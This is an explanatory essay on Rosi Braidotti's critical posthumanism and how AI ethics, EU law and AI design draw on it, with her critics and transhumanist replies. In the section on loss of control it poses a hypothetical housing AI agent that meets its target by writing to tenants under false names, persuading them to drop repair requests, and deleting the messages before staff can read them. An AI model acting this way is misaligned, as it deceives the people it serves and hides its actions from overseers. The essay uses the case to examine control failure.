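# Rosi Braidotti's influence on posthumanist approaches to AI ethics and technology studies

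## What do Braidotti's main concepts mean?

Rosi Braidotti is a feminist philosopher, professor emerita at Utrecht University, and a leading theorist of critical posthumanism, which critiques both the supposedly universal "Man" of European thought and human supremacy over other species. Born in Italy and raised in Australia, she studied at the Sorbonne and began teaching at Utrecht in 1988, according to Harvard's Graduate School of Design. People who work on AI ethics, law, machine-learning design and digital art have borrowed her terms, which are hard to follow out of order because each builds on the earlier ones.

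In *Posthuman, All Too Human*, her Tanner Lectures at Yale, Braidotti (2017) uses "posthuman" for a historical condition that people already live in, and for a way of understanding the subject, meaning whoever thinks, acts and is responsible for their actions. The word causes confusion because transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome humans' present biological and mental limits, use it for a future being with capacities far beyond ours.

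### The nomadic subject

Braidotti uses "humanism" to mean the tradition that takes a rational "Man" as the measure of what is human. In *Posthuman Critical Theory*, Braidotti (2016) describes this Man as male, white, urban, heterosexual, a speaker of a standard language and a full citizen of a recognised state. Her 1994 book *Nomadic Subjects* presents an alternative, the nomadic subject, which has a body and a social position but no fixed essence. It takes shape through its relations with others and keeps changing.

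Braidotti calls the nomad a figuration, a figure that maps a real social position and also helps people imagine alternatives to it. Becoming nomadic means loosening one's hold on a settled identity, and it begins with an honest account of one's own power and privileges, which Braidotti calls a cartography. The concept has little to do with travel. Braidotti notes that global capitalism sets migrant workers, refugees, tourists and frequent flyers in motion, but she denies that this kind of movement transforms anyone ethically.

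Braidotti studied in Paris with Luce Irigaray, Gilles Deleuze and Michel Foucault, and her concept of the nomadic subject combines ideas from the first two. Irigaray argued that philosophy's supposedly neutral "he" is actually a man, so that women appear only as his defective copies. Braidotti takes from her the claim that difference is positive, meaning that to differ from Man is not to fall short of him. From Deleuze, who wrote much of his work with Félix Guattari, she takes the idea that identity is a process of becoming and that desire is a productive force, rather than the sign of a lack, as the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan had treated it. Deleuze's emphasis on constant change could easily obscure the particular experience of women, while Irigaray's emphasis on sexual difference could create a new fixed identity. Braidotti wants a subject that changes but still has to account for its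 own position.

### Zoe and bios

Braidotti also widens the subject beyond the human. In *Homo Sacer*, the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben distinguishes two ancient Greek words for life. He uses zoe for the bare fact of living, which humans share with animals, and bios for a way of life within a political community. He argues that political power rests on deciding whose life has political standing. Those it casts out keep only "bare life", and others may kill them without committing murder. The concentration camp is the extreme case. Agamben therefore treats life without political form mainly as exposure to death.

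Braidotti keeps Agamben's terms, zoe and bios, but gives zoe a positive meaning. She defines it as a life force that humans and non-humans share and that generates new bodies, relations and capacities. Bios is the part of life that European thought reserved for the human citizen. In a footnote, Braidotti calls her definition of zoe radically different from Agamben's negative one, and faults him for erasing feminist work on the politics of birth and death. She accepts that states abandon people to die, and often writes about refugee camps and drone warfare, but she refuses to define life by that abandonment.

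Braidotti bases this reversal on monism, the view that everything consists of one kind of matter, which she takes from Spinoza. *The Posthuman* (2013) argues that nature and culture form a continuum, and that living matter organises itself without a human mind giving it form. From this she draws post-anthropocentrism, the rejection of a hierarchy that places the human species above all other life. Enthusiasts tend to skip her warning that capitalism is already post-anthropocentric in its own way, since it trades in seeds, cells, animals and human data and makes them equally disposable. Her "zoe-centred egalitarianism" is a reply to that market equality. By the time of the Tanner Lectures she had extended the idea to machines, and there she describes intelligence as spread across living matter and self-organising technological networks.

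### Two accounts of the posthuman convergence

In the Tanner Lectures, the posthuman convergence is the meeting of two critiques. Posthumanism rejects the ideal of Man as the universal measure, and post-anthropocentrism rejects the ranking of species. Braidotti insists that the two have separate histories. The distinction is useful because a person can accept one critique without the other. A campaigner for women's rights can reject the male universal and still eat meat, while an animal-rights lawyer can reject species hierarchy and never consider race. Braidotti argues that when the critiques meet, their combined effects are greater than the sum of their separate effects.

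The later definition seems to describe something different. In *Posthuman Ethics for AI*, Braidotti (2025) calls the convergence one of "the digital, technological, environmental, and social", which are all features of the world rather than critiques.

Braidotti describes the convergence both as a situation and as the thinking that the situation demands. The two accounts fit together loosely and do not mark a change of mind. In *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti (2019) defines the convergence as the meeting of the critiques of humanism and anthropocentrism, and places it between the Fourth Industrial Revolution (robotics, AI, biotechnology) and the Sixth Extinction, the present mass dying of species. In a Harvard lecture from the same year, published as *Posthuman Knowledge* (Braidotti, 2025), she again places it between those two events, but says that it "calls for" the two critiques.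 The slides of a lecture in Denmark, *The Critical Posthumanities* (Braidotti, 2021), return to the first definition.

Inequality is part of both the condition Braidotti describes and her critique of it. In the German text *Posthumanes Wissen*, Braidotti (2024) describes the convergence as planetary and as combining rapid change with persistent inequality, and she does not reduce any of it to technology. Using one name for both the condition and the critique can cause confusion, as her critics have noticed.

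### The critical posthumanities and affirmative ethics

Braidotti uses the term "critical posthumanities" for fields, such as the environmental and digital humanities, that no longer take "Man" as their foundation or only object of study. *Posthuman Knowledge* (Braidotti, 2019) follows this change through subjectivity, the production of knowledge and the academic humanities. She traces these fields to two waves of "studies". Scholars in gender, race and postcolonial studies questioned who counted as human, and those in animal, plant and algorithm studies later questioned why research should centre on humans at all.

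Braidotti recognizes that new fields also attract money. Borrowing from Deleuze and Guattari, she separates "Major science", which serves profit and established institutions, from "minor science", which grows out of marginal communities and activism. Each field contains both. Corporate ideas of sustainability helped build the environmental humanities, for example, and so did ecofeminism and indigenous philosophy. The distinction depends on whom the knowledge serves and who helped produce it.

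Braidotti's ethical test comes from Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677). Spinoza used the word *conatus* for each thing's striving to persevere in its being. He held that joy accompanies an increase in a being's power to act, and sadness a decrease. Braidotti builds her affirmative ethics on this idea. She considers a relation good if it increases what people and other beings can do and become together, and bad if it blocks them. She uses the Latin words *potestas* for power that restricts and *potentia* for power that enables. She uses "morality" to mean rules and "ethics" to mean asking what a relation does to the powers of those in it.

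Braidotti's Tanner Lectures describe the ethical task as working through pain until those who suffered it can act again. They count violence, betrayal and trauma as real harms, so "affirmative" does not mean cheerful. Refusal also has a place, provided that saying "no" also expresses a desire for something else. Her 2016 list of criteria includes being non-profit, emphasizing the collective, being open to relations and giving creativity a central role. The phrase she repeats most often is "we are in this together but we are not one and the same".

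### An invented example: triage by algorithm

In an invented case, a hospital's emergency department buys an algorithm that sorts arriving patients into five levels of urgency. The vendor trained it on 200,000 past visits, after dropping another 8,000 records as incomplete. An auditor checks accuracy (how often the level matches what doctors later found) and fairness (whether the algorithm misses urgent cases equally often across sex, age and ethnic group). The algorithm misses 5% of urgent cases in every group and passes the audit.

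An analyst using the idea of the nomadic subject would start with the 8,000 people missing from the data. Some may have had no address, and others may have described their symptoms through a daughter because the hospital had no interpreter. The audit cannot compare error rates for these people, and in her 2025 essay Braidotti objects to treating difference as "error" or "noise" in this way. The analyst would also ask what each number records. A cleaner who is afraid of losing her shift may tell the nurse that her pain is a three. The database then stores the three as a measure of her pain, although it partly reflects her job insecurity.

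Zoe draws attention to nonhuman life, such as viruses. People ranked at level four may wait six hours beside others with influenza, so the ranking also affects how viruses spread, which patient-level error rates don't measure. Zoe also raises a question about ownership, since the vendor may turn the patients' heartbeats and blood results into a product that it sells elsewhere.

Engineers already test whether a model still works when conditions differ from its training data. The convergence adds a reason to test several conditions jointly. Extreme heat, flats without cooling and an algorithm trained on data from mild summers may each look manageable alone, but during a heatwave the people in the hottest flats face all three at once, and the servers need cooling too.

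In the critical posthumanities, analysts examine the research itself, including who chose its questions. Here, the vendor chose the question for its own validation study. Triage nurses, interpreters and patient groups know things about arrivals that the data don't include, and Braidotti's approach would treat them as producers of knowledge, with a say in what the study measures. Suppose the model also uses missed appointments as a predictor. A missed appointment can mean that the patient was careless, or that the clinic closes before the patient's bus arrives. Braidotti criticises research that calls on individuals to take moral responsibility for their health without raising questions of power and social justice.

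In affirmative ethics, the test of an arrangement is how it affects people's capacity to act. Two hospitals, for example, could run the same algorithm with identical error rates. In one, a nurse can override a score in ten seconds, and the team discusses the overrides every Friday. In the other, each override requires a written defence, and after a month the nurses stop overriding scores. The hospitals would score the same in an audit of error rates but very differently under Braidotti's ethics.

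Health equity researchers would ask several of these questions without drawing on Spinoza. The concepts also provide no method for weighing the answers against each other, for instance when isolating infectious patients makes everyone else wait longer.

### Objections to the foundations

Simon Susen, a sociologist at City, University of London, accepts much of Braidotti's diagnosis but doubts its foundations. In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition* (2022), he accuses her of hidden essentialism. Braidotti denies that humans have a fixed nature, yet she describes the subject as malleable, unpredictable, multiple and above all relational. Susen argues that every human being has these traits simply by being human, so her description amounts to a theory of human nature.

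Braidotti can reply that she rejects only an essence that belongs to humans alone. In the Tanner Lectures, she speaks openly of an "essence proper to all things", by which she means their relational force. This clears her of contradiction but leads to another of Susen's objections. Susen argues that if plants, cells, rocks and networks all count as subjects, the word refers to "everything and nothing". If only humans count, Susen adds, it is false that "we" are all becoming posthuman, because class, gender and ethnicity affect how far anyone has become so.

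Braidotti has a strong answer to the human half of this dilemma. She treats "we" as a group that people still have to put together, and she asks for careful maps of the different degrees to which each of us counts as human. The non-human half is harder to answer. She says that beings differ in the degree and force of their powers, which allows for differences between a nurse and a network, but she never says how much power a being needs to be a subject.

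The gap matters most for responsibility, and there Susen has the stronger argument. Susen argues that a theory of moral agency has to explain which faculties make someone answerable, and that humans have such faculties in a distinctive form (reason, language, self-awareness). A theory that passes over them, on this view, risks putting human rights on a level with the claims of any other entity. Braidotti explicitly declines to extend "human" rights to all organisms, and she asks thinkers to account for their own position. Yet the Tanner Lectures also locate the ethical core of a subject in its relational capacity rather than its moral intentions. An algorithm has many relations too, so when the triage system misses a heart attack, that definition does not explain why the hospital has to answer for it and the software does not.

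He is less convincing on two other points. He reads Major and minor science as a crude opposition between bad and good research, at odds with Braidotti's claim to reject binaries. But she describes constant negotiation between the two, and she notes that the minority-driven side of the digital humanities includes a sizeable right-wing component, so she does not romanticise it. He also finds it incoherent to lean towards anti-humanism and still endorse humanist values, since humanists believe in distinctive human traits and anti-humanists call that belief an illusion. But one can share a tradition's values while rejecting its theory of human nature, and in the passage he quotes from *The Posthuman*, Braidotti says only that ideals such as social justice, academic freedom and anti-racism are compatible with the best humanist values.

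Mark Carrigan and Douglas Porpora write as critical realists, who separate what exists from what anyone knows about it. In *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti's Posthumanism* (2021), they accuse Braidotti of "epochal theorising", a term they take from the sociologist Mike Savage. Writers who theorise this way declare a new age, group many changes under its name, and offer an overview that no evidence could test. Braidotti does cite cases, including lab-grown meat and Spanish greenhouses where unregistered migrants pick the crop. She also calls the developments she describes "empirically verifiable", but in context that phrase refers to the growth of new academic fields. This growth doesn't show that the age has changed, since universities could start new programmes even if it hadn't.

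Carrigan and Porpora's second argument starts from a sentence in Braidotti's 2019 book about changing understandings of "the conceptual structure of matter itself". They object that theories, not matter, have a conceptual structure. If Braidotti conflates the two, she cannot tell a change in the world from a change in how people describe it, and she ends up close to the social constructionism she rejects. A monist can answer that thinking is something matter does, so a new concept is also a new event in the world. That reply is reasonable as metaphysics, but it does not help a researcher who needs to know whether patients have become sicker or the hospital has only changed its coding. The double use of "convergence" has the same weakness.

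They also challenge Braidotti's view that legal standing for non-humans is progress. A river may well benefit from it, but a manufacturer could use the legal personhood of its robots to shield itself from claims by the workers it dismissed, and companies have long had legal personhood themselves. Braidotti could draw a defence from her earlier work, where she warns against treating the posthuman as inherently progressive and sets a non-profit criterion that would rule out this use of personhood. But she would have to write that limit into the legal proposal, because a court will not infer it from her ethics.

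The last objection concerns affirmative ethics. Carrigan and Porpora find Braidotti's defence of the human subject the most compelling part of her account, at a time when many posthumanists would rather drop the concept altogether. But they object that she doesn't state the conditions under which people manage to change. Without such a statement, they argue, the ethics amounts to saying that if people can change, things can change. Braidotti leaves the conditions open on purpose. She writes that people have to create them together and cannot derive them from the present state of affairs; her criteria are frames for experiment, not commands. This explains the omission, but a hospital manager could accept her ethics in full and still not know whether another nurse on the night shift or a right to appeal a triage score would do more for the patients at level four.

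## How does Braidotti's view of AI differ from transhumanism?

### Two meanings of "posthuman"

For transhumanists, "posthuman" describes a kind of being that does not exist yet. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He considers three capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding well to other people). A woman who was still fit at 170 would therefore be posthuman even if her intelligence were ordinary.

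By this definition nobody is posthuman yet, whereas in Braidotti's sense everyone already lives in the posthuman condition, including people who will never own a smartphone. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles uses the word to mean something completely different, and he suspects that the word causes more confusion than clarity. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, makes the same distinction from the perspective of critical posthumanism. He assigns to transhumanism the popular story in which humans turn into posthumans by merging with technology, or in which AI replaces them.

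Bostrom and Braidotti also approach death differently. In a passage from *The Posthuman* that Harvard GSD quotes, Braidotti writes that death is "behind us" because we are already aware that we are finite and living on borrowed time. Bostrom wants medicine to delay death, and he suspects that people want longer lives than they admit. In a survey he cites, 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a person can accept that she will die and still want a much longer life.

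### The argument of "Posthuman Ethics for AI"

Braidotti argues against transhumanism in *Posthuman Ethics for AI*, a short essay from August 2025. In it, she calls herself a technophile and professes "pride and joy" in the achievements of science and technology. Her background is in cyberfeminism, a 1990s movement of artists, hackers and theorists who wanted to take over digital technology rather than avoid it. She objects to the people who control AI and to what they want from it.

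Braidotti starts from a change in how people relate to machines. In the industrial age, the machine was the human's opposite, both frightening and attractive. In *Rosi Braidotti on the Posthuman (Part 1!)* (2021), an episode of the feminism and technology podcast The Good Robot, she gives the example of the robot Maria in the film *Metropolis*, who both leads a revolution and threatens the future. Today people wear devices in their ears and let them do some of their perceiving and calculating, so Braidotti thinks no clear border remains between human and machine. She therefore has no interest in protecting a natural human from AI. Transhumanists would agree with her up to this point.

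Braidotti also accuses transhumanists of looking so far ahead that they neglect the damage to the Earth now. Her main example is Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars. On The Good Robot, she says Musk believes that the Earth is exhausted and that he owes it to future generations to fetch resources from space. She sees in this a "logic of sacrifice" that gives up the old planet for a new one. She also expects settlers to take the old social order with them. NASA has put Leonardo's Vitruvian Man, a perfectly proportioned male figure that leaves out most human bodies, on its astronauts' patches. Braidotti reads the drawing as a summary of humanism.

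Braidotti also argues that transhumanists ignore the social and economic effects of technology. Enhancement takes place in societies that already rank people by sex and race and where a few people hold most of the wealth. As a feminist and a member of the LGBTQ+ community, she asks who will get to be enhanced, by which procedures and for what purpose.

Her charge about the false universal is the most original of the four. She argues that the companies behind AI speak of "humanity" as a single group that AI will either liberate or endanger. This idea, which she calls corporate "pan-humanism", hides the fact that some people have never counted as fully human. She connects it to software used at borders and in drone strikes, which calculates the probability that a person belongs to the category "suspect". The software learns that category from a dominant set of data, so any racial bias in the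 data carries over into the probability. Braidotti refers to "recent scholarship" here but names no system and gives no error rate, so readers have to look elsewhere for the evidence.

Finally, Braidotti accuses transhumanists of serving concentrated corporate power. Their promise that humans will outgrow every limit comes from a few very rich men whose politics she considers traditional and even reactionary. She borrows the term "techno-feudalism", which compares the owners of digital platforms to feudal lords, and writes that these men and their political allies fear women's empowerment and "ethnic replacement".

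### Braidotti's alternative

Braidotti proposes regulating AI, for instance along the lines of the European Commission's proposals, which have legal critics. She also wants new infrastructure, with decentralised networks, open access and community-run projects. The cyberfeminist part of her programme is to take control of the algorithms and turn them against anyone who wants to impose "one dominant code", so that marginalised groups could use AI to empower themselves.

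Braidotti is most concrete about this when she discusses reproduction in the second half of The Good Robot's podcast interview, *Rosi Braidotti* (2021). In the early 1970s, the feminist Shulamith Firestone hoped that reproductive technology would come with a revolution. Instead, Braidotti says, Silicon Valley firms added embryo freezing to their health packages so that women could have careers first and children later. Braidotti thinks simply opposing this is useless, and suggests demanding free reproductive technologies for everybody. "They are redesigning the human," she says, and she wants the people humanism left out to take part. She also doesn't want the redesign to harm the planet, as the title of her later chapter, *Good Technology is Earthly* (2024), indicates. The chapter appeared in a book also called *The Good Robot*, edited by Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney.

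The remedies are hard to combine. A regulator can inspect six large companies far more easily than six thousand community projects, and a decentralised network has no central organisation to fine. Stricter rules may also favour the largest firms, which can afford the lawyers. Braidotti does not explain which remedy should take priority when they conflict.

### Transhumanist replies

Bostrom (2005) answered several of these charges in *Transhumanist Values*, twenty years before Braidotti's essay. He makes wide access a basic condition of the transhumanist project. Ideally, everyone should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and he considers it a failing if only a tiny elite gets it. He thinks it wrong to impose a single standard of improvement on anyone, rejects racism, sexism and speciesism, and extends moral concern to all sentient beings. He also lists widening inequality and the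 loss of ecological diversity among the possible bad outcomes.

Transhumanists as a group do not ignore social effects, but a narrower version of Braidotti's criticism still applies to Bostrom. He uses wide access mainly as a reason to develop the technology quickly, because about 150,000 people die every day without it. But inventing a treatment sooner doesn't get it to people who cannot pay for it, and Bostrom names no institution that would. He accepts economic growth as a rough proxy for technological progress, while admitting that it leaves out fair distribution and ecological diversity. In the 2008 paper, he sets social consequences aside entirely to ask whether a posthuman life would be good for the person living it. Braidotti would put fair distribution, ecological diversity and social consequences first.

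Bostrom's best reply to the charge of a false universal comes from a paper aimed at other critics. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues against "bioconservatives" such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who fear that enhancement will destroy human dignity. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, and argues that posthumans could have both. Fukuyama worries that if new kinds of being gain moral status, some humans will lose theirs. Bostrom replies that Western societies have extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people, and he sees no sign that one group's gain must lower another's status. On this view, the old universal was false because it excluded people, and it can be corrected by including them.

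Braidotti is concerned with the terms on which excluded people are included. A face-recognition system at a border, for example, may work badly on dark skin. Engineers can add more dark-skinned faces to its data until it recognises everyone equally well. This is a kind of inclusion, but it also makes the system better at tracking migrants, who may not want to be tracked. Inclusion therefore doesn't by itself settle whether the system should be built, although Bostrom could object to the surveillance on other grounds, since he defends individual rights.

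Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher at John Cabot University in Rome, responds in *Entering the Intellectual Discourses on "On Transhumanism"* to a related accusation, which a colleague had attributed to Braidotti among others, that transhumanists put humans at the centre of everything. He argues that this belief can't be essential to transhumanism because some transhumanists don't hold it. He and others want personhood for some non-human animals, and perhaps one day for AI systems with bodies. Their ethics centres on persons, who need not be human. Critical posthumanists often dislike this too, because it divides the world into persons and everything else. Sorgner answers that personhood can come in degrees, and that he regards it only as a useful fiction.

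He then attacks relational ethics, which includes Braidotti's. He argues that if relations matter morally, society may judge him by his friends' conduct, such as illegal drug use, and that this opens the way to paternalism. The argument does not apply to Braidotti, because she asks what a relation enables people to do, which is different from holding one person responsible for another's habits.

Sorgner is more vulnerable to criticism on the environment. He holds that a thing matters morally if it can suffer, so he thinks it makes no sense to speak of the planet's health, and he sees nothing wrong with selling marble from the mountains around Carrara. He wants governments to address climate change, and he expects better living standards to reduce pressure on the environment by lowering birth rates. But he claims that nobody can harm people who don't exist yet. This seems mistaken, since someone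 who buries a landmine today can injure a child born next year. Braidotti's complaint about neglect of the Earth therefore has some force against him, even though he is a transhumanist with little interest in the far future.

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, gives a bolder reply to the charge of a false universal. He coined the critical term "cishuman", modelled on "cisgender", for the assumption that only those born as *Homo sapiens* can count as human. For him, transhumanism amplifies humanity's distinctive good features without limit. If birth is not a condition, anyone with those features can count as human, whatever their body. But someone has to choose the features. According to Sorgner, Fuller gives moral weight to rationality, and Braidotti's history of humanism is largely about people excluded for supposedly lacking reason. Removing the biological test would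 leave this older test of reason in place.

### One target or several?

Fuller also thinks Sorgner's transhumanism is itself cishuman and bioconservative, partly because Sorgner doubts that people could live on as digital uploads. Sorgner defends himself against this criticism in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*. The two disagree about who can become transhuman and what has moral standing, so it is hard to treat transhumanism as a single doctrine.

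Braidotti often treats transhumanists as a single group. On the podcast The Good Robot, she cites Bostrom, Musk and Silicon Valley "as a whole" as examples of transhumanism and attributes one ethos to them all. In the 2025 essay, she also faults transhumanism for "long termism". According to the notes for her interview on the podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof, she regards modern transhumanism, championed by Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, as an attempt by tech oligarchies to replace democracy with hierarchical societies.

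Transhumanism, longtermism and the billionaires' politics are separate positions, and a person can hold any one without the others. Transhumanists want people to be free to exceed their biological limits. Longtermists think the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. The billionaires' politics concerns who should own and govern technology. Sorgner, for example, accepts transhumanism but denies that individuals must care about future people, and he supports a liberal, social-democratic state.

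Braidotti's case is stronger with Bostrom. He calls global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of transhumanism because extinction would end any chance of exploring posthuman life, and this ties enhancement closely to the long-term future. Braidotti could also say that she is describing an alliance rather than a doctrine, since logically separate ideas can spread together when the same people fund them. That claim is reasonable, but it needs evidence about money and influence, and her essay traces no donation, contract or decision from a transhumanist idea to a company's conduct. Her criticism of monopoly would be stronger if she left out transhumanism, since a firm can dominate the AI market without aiming to enhance humans.

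### A humanist objection from the left

Transhumanists think Braidotti distrusts enhancement too much, but the Marxist critic Jan Rehmann thinks posthumanism has weakened the opposition to transhumanism. His paper *'Like a Face Drawn in the Sand at the Edge of the Sea'* (2026), published in *Historical Materialism* in September, traces anti-humanist thought from Louis Althusser, who treated people as effects of social structures, through Deleuze, Foucault and the early Judith Butler to the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who extends agency to matter. At each stage, Rehmann argues, the people who act and intervene disappear from the theory. He also argues that if nothing is special about humans, they escape responsibility for what they do to nature. He considers this dangerous when ecological catastrophe and a "hightech-fascist transhumanism" threaten humanity together. He wants anti-fascists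 to return to the humanism of the *Internationale*, whose refrain promises to unite the human race.

Braidotti builds on Deleuze and Foucault, so the objection applies to her too. Judging from her other work, she would probably answer that she never gave up the acting subject. Carrigan and Porpora, who are hostile to much of her theory, praise her for keeping it. She would probably add that "humanity" is a poor term to rally around because the companies already use it. In the 2025 essay she writes that a general appeal to the defence of humanity "does not cut it" for her. Yet on The Good Robot she imagines a political party of "Earthlings" who would look after this planet, and she speaks of a posthumanist defence of the human.

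She and Rehmann therefore oppose the same enemy but disagree about how to organise against it. The abstract of a later article, *Intelligence, Affirmative Ethics and the Anti-Fascist Life* (Braidotti, 2025), describes ethical subjects who "collectively defy unity" while remaining accountable. They work through anger, greed and fear together, and they look for "micro-fascisms", small attachments to domination, as well as for despots. The abstract does not mention AI, but the idea of micro-fascisms adds to the essay on AI, where nearly all the blame falls on billionaires and politicians. A manager who enjoys watching her staff through tracking software would also have to change, whoever owns the software.

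This answers Rehmann's point about agency better than his point about unity. Warehouse workers, migrants at a border and people who live beside a data centre have different complaints against the same few firms. Braidotti can explain why nobody should speak for all of them in advance, but Rehmann can more easily explain why they should support each other when their interests conflict, because he thinks they already have something in common as human beings.

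### Existential threats and loss of control

Braidotti writes that the centralised business model of digital capitalism poses "serious existential threats to our collective futures", by which she means concentrated power and the end of democratic government. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A lasting tyranny might fit both descriptions, but Bostrom's definition also covers an AI system that escapes everyone's control, including its owners'. He wrote in his paper on dignity that anyone who wanted to launch a superintelligent machine should first have to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternative. In 2005, however, he called the scenario science fiction.

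Braidotti comes closest to this problem when she discusses *Novacene*, in which the scientist James Lovelock imagines a future where humans depend on the kindness of far faster machines. On The Good Robot, she calls this "a bit of science fiction" and turns to the people such a future would exclude and the state of the environment, both of which she thinks Lovelock left out.

Control could also fail on a much smaller scale than Lovelock's. In a hypothetical case, Braidotti's reforms have succeeded, and a cooperative of cities owns an AI agent that helps run public housing. Its developers trained it on diverse data, and tenants sit on the cooperative's board. The cities ask the agent to shorten the waiting list for repairs. It does so by writing to tenants under false names and persuading some of them to withdraw their requests, and it deletes the messages before the staff can read them.

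The cities decided what the agent was for, but neither public ownership nor more diverse data makes it keep to that purpose. Braidotti's reforms might help indirectly, by easing the commercial pressure to release systems early. Regulators could also require tests for this kind of deception. But she wants AI regulated because of discrimination, surveillance and monopoly, and a regulator who checked only for those could approve the agent.

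Her description of AI as "computational statistics to the nth power" doesn't settle the matter either. It helps her explain bias, because a system that learns from common cases can easily fail people whose cases are rare. Others use the same idea to make broader claims. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of the journal issue that contains her anti-fascist article, Kousoulas and Radman (2025) define intelligence as the ability to pose a problem properly, and they remark in a footnote that AI systems may be said to "predict the past". But a system that learns from old data can do more than repeat it. For example, a system that has learned from millions of old letters can write a new one to influence a particular tenant, and knowing that the system works by statistics would not tell the tenant what to expect.

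## How have AI ethics, law and machine-learning design used her concepts?

A work about AI can cite Braidotti in passing, build its argument on her concepts, or use them to change a design or a rule. One way to tell whether a work depends on her concepts is to delete every mention of her and see whether the argument still holds. Showing that her concepts changed a design or a rule requires further evidence, such as a system that engineers built differently or a law that legislators amended. The test also has to separate her influence from that of Karen Barad, N. Katherine Hayles and Donna Haraway, whom posthumanist writers on AI often cite alongside her.

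### European law and autonomous weapons

The European Union calls its approach to AI "human-centric". Krištofík, who teaches law at Masaryk University in Czechia, argues in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this approach defeats the aims of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024.

The Act promotes human-centric AI without defining it, so Krištofík turns to the guidelines of the expert group that advised the European Commission. They give the human being a "unique and inalienable moral status", mention other living beings as part of the "human ecosystem", and describe AI as a tool that people must keep under control. Krištofík identifies the human in these texts with Braidotti's "Man", the rational, property-owning individual. He reads the risks listed by earlier advisers, such as the loss of skills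 and self-determination, as the worries of someone whose job defines him, and a law written around such a person can easily overlook everyone else.

Krištofík thinks the Act undermines its own aims. It relies on human oversight, which he considers nearly impossible when a system's workings are opaque. It promises to protect the environment, but lawmakers added that promise to Article 1 late in the process. Because it treats humans and technology as opposed, every protection for people also looks like a limit on innovation.

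As an alternative, Krištofík combines Braidotti's ideas with those of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the expert group who later called the human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true". In Floridi's information ethics, everything that exists has inherent and equal value because it is part of one informational environment, the "infosphere". Krištofík argues that the two thinkers are compatible because both draw on Spinoza and neither starts from a hierarchy with humans at the top. He calls the result "ontocentric" jurisprudence, meaning that it centres on whatever exists.

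Krištofík wants lawyers to reinterpret the Act and legislators to redesign it gradually. Oversight under Article 14 would no longer depend on one person approving an output. Developers would have to disclose more, monitoring would continue throughout a system's use, and people across the organisation would need to understand the system. In the triage example, the nurse reading the score would no longer be the only safeguard. Explanations, which he connects to Articles 13 and 17, would have to help the people affected by a system take part in governing it. Environmental assessment would begin at the start of a project, and those assessing fundamental rights would have to ask whose interests their assessments leave out. National authorities and the European AI Office would also have to give excluded groups a voice.

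Most of these reforms are sensible, but few need the new ontology. The Act already makes providers of high-risk systems document them and monitor them after sale, and a legislator could demand an environmental assessment simply because people need clean water. The ontology matters when interests conflict, and there it creates a problem. If a patient, a river and the triage software all begin with equal value, a judge needs some reason to put the patient first. The "inalienable" status that Krištofík criticises provided that reason. He insists that his framework preserves human dignity, but he doesn't explain how it would rank a person's dignity against the claims of anything else.

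In a riskier conclusion, he suggests that giving up the assumption of constant human control would let AI operate without "rigid oversight" and so encourage innovation. But if people cannot oversee a system properly, that is at least as good a reason to delay the system as to relax the rule. To support his relational view, he cites research by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella on AI in courts. He says it shows that accountability improves when courts build AI into their work instead of treating it as an outside tool. Courts, however, have identifiable judges, written reasons and appeals, and a company that screens job applicants may have none of these.

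Krištofík's article relies on Braidotti's concepts for much of its account of who the "human" in the law is. He also relies on Jannice Käll, who developed critical posthumanism as a legal method, and his proposed alternative draws more on Floridi. The article has not changed any legal rules. Krištofík uses Braidotti's concepts to criticize the foundations of the European approach to regulation, which she commends and would like to see enforced. A person can support a law while disliking its conception of the human, but Braidotti's endorsement suggests that she doesn't think this conception makes the law useless.

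Diplomats and lawyers often ask that autonomous weapons remain under "meaningful human control". Krištofík cites John Williams's objection that the "human" in this phrase is the rational, rights-holding individual in charge of the weapon, while the people living under the drones are left out of the discussion.

Emily Jones, an international lawyer who later co-edited a book with Braidotti, published a posthuman-feminist analysis of autonomous weapons in 2018. She combined critical posthumanism with xenofeminism, a feminist movement that wants to repurpose technology. The legal debate concentrated on future machines that would kill without a human decision, but Jones pointed out that humans and machines already make such decisions together. For example, an operator may press the button after software has chosen which of forty moving dots to mark in red. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would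 not cover that arrangement. Jones's argument depends on the posthumanist claim that humans and machines are already entangled, so it draws on Braidotti's tradition, though other posthumanists make the same claim. Her analysis recommends a different focus for the law but is still some way from changing it.

### Moral standing and automated decisions

Philosophers usually ask whether a being can suffer, or is conscious, before they grant it moral standing. Nobody knows how to verify either in a machine. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, therefore propose to look at the relationship between a person and an AI system. Their framework, Relate, sorts interactions into four tiers:

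- Tier 0 covers tools such as calculators and search engines, for which existing product rules are enough.
- Tier 1 covers systems that adapt to a user, such as recommendation algorithms. Users should know that the system is adapting and how.
- Tier 2 covers systems that remember people and adjust to their emotions. Designers become accountable for the bonds that result.
- Tier 3 covers companions designed for long-term attachment, such as the app Replika. These call for "graduated moral consideration".

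Pasandi and Pasandi apply a tiered framework to LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine declared sentient in 2022 after months of conversation. Google denied the claim and fired him. Pasandi and Pasandi place the case in tier 2 and argue that both sides asked only whether LaMDA was conscious, not how its design had convinced a trained engineer.

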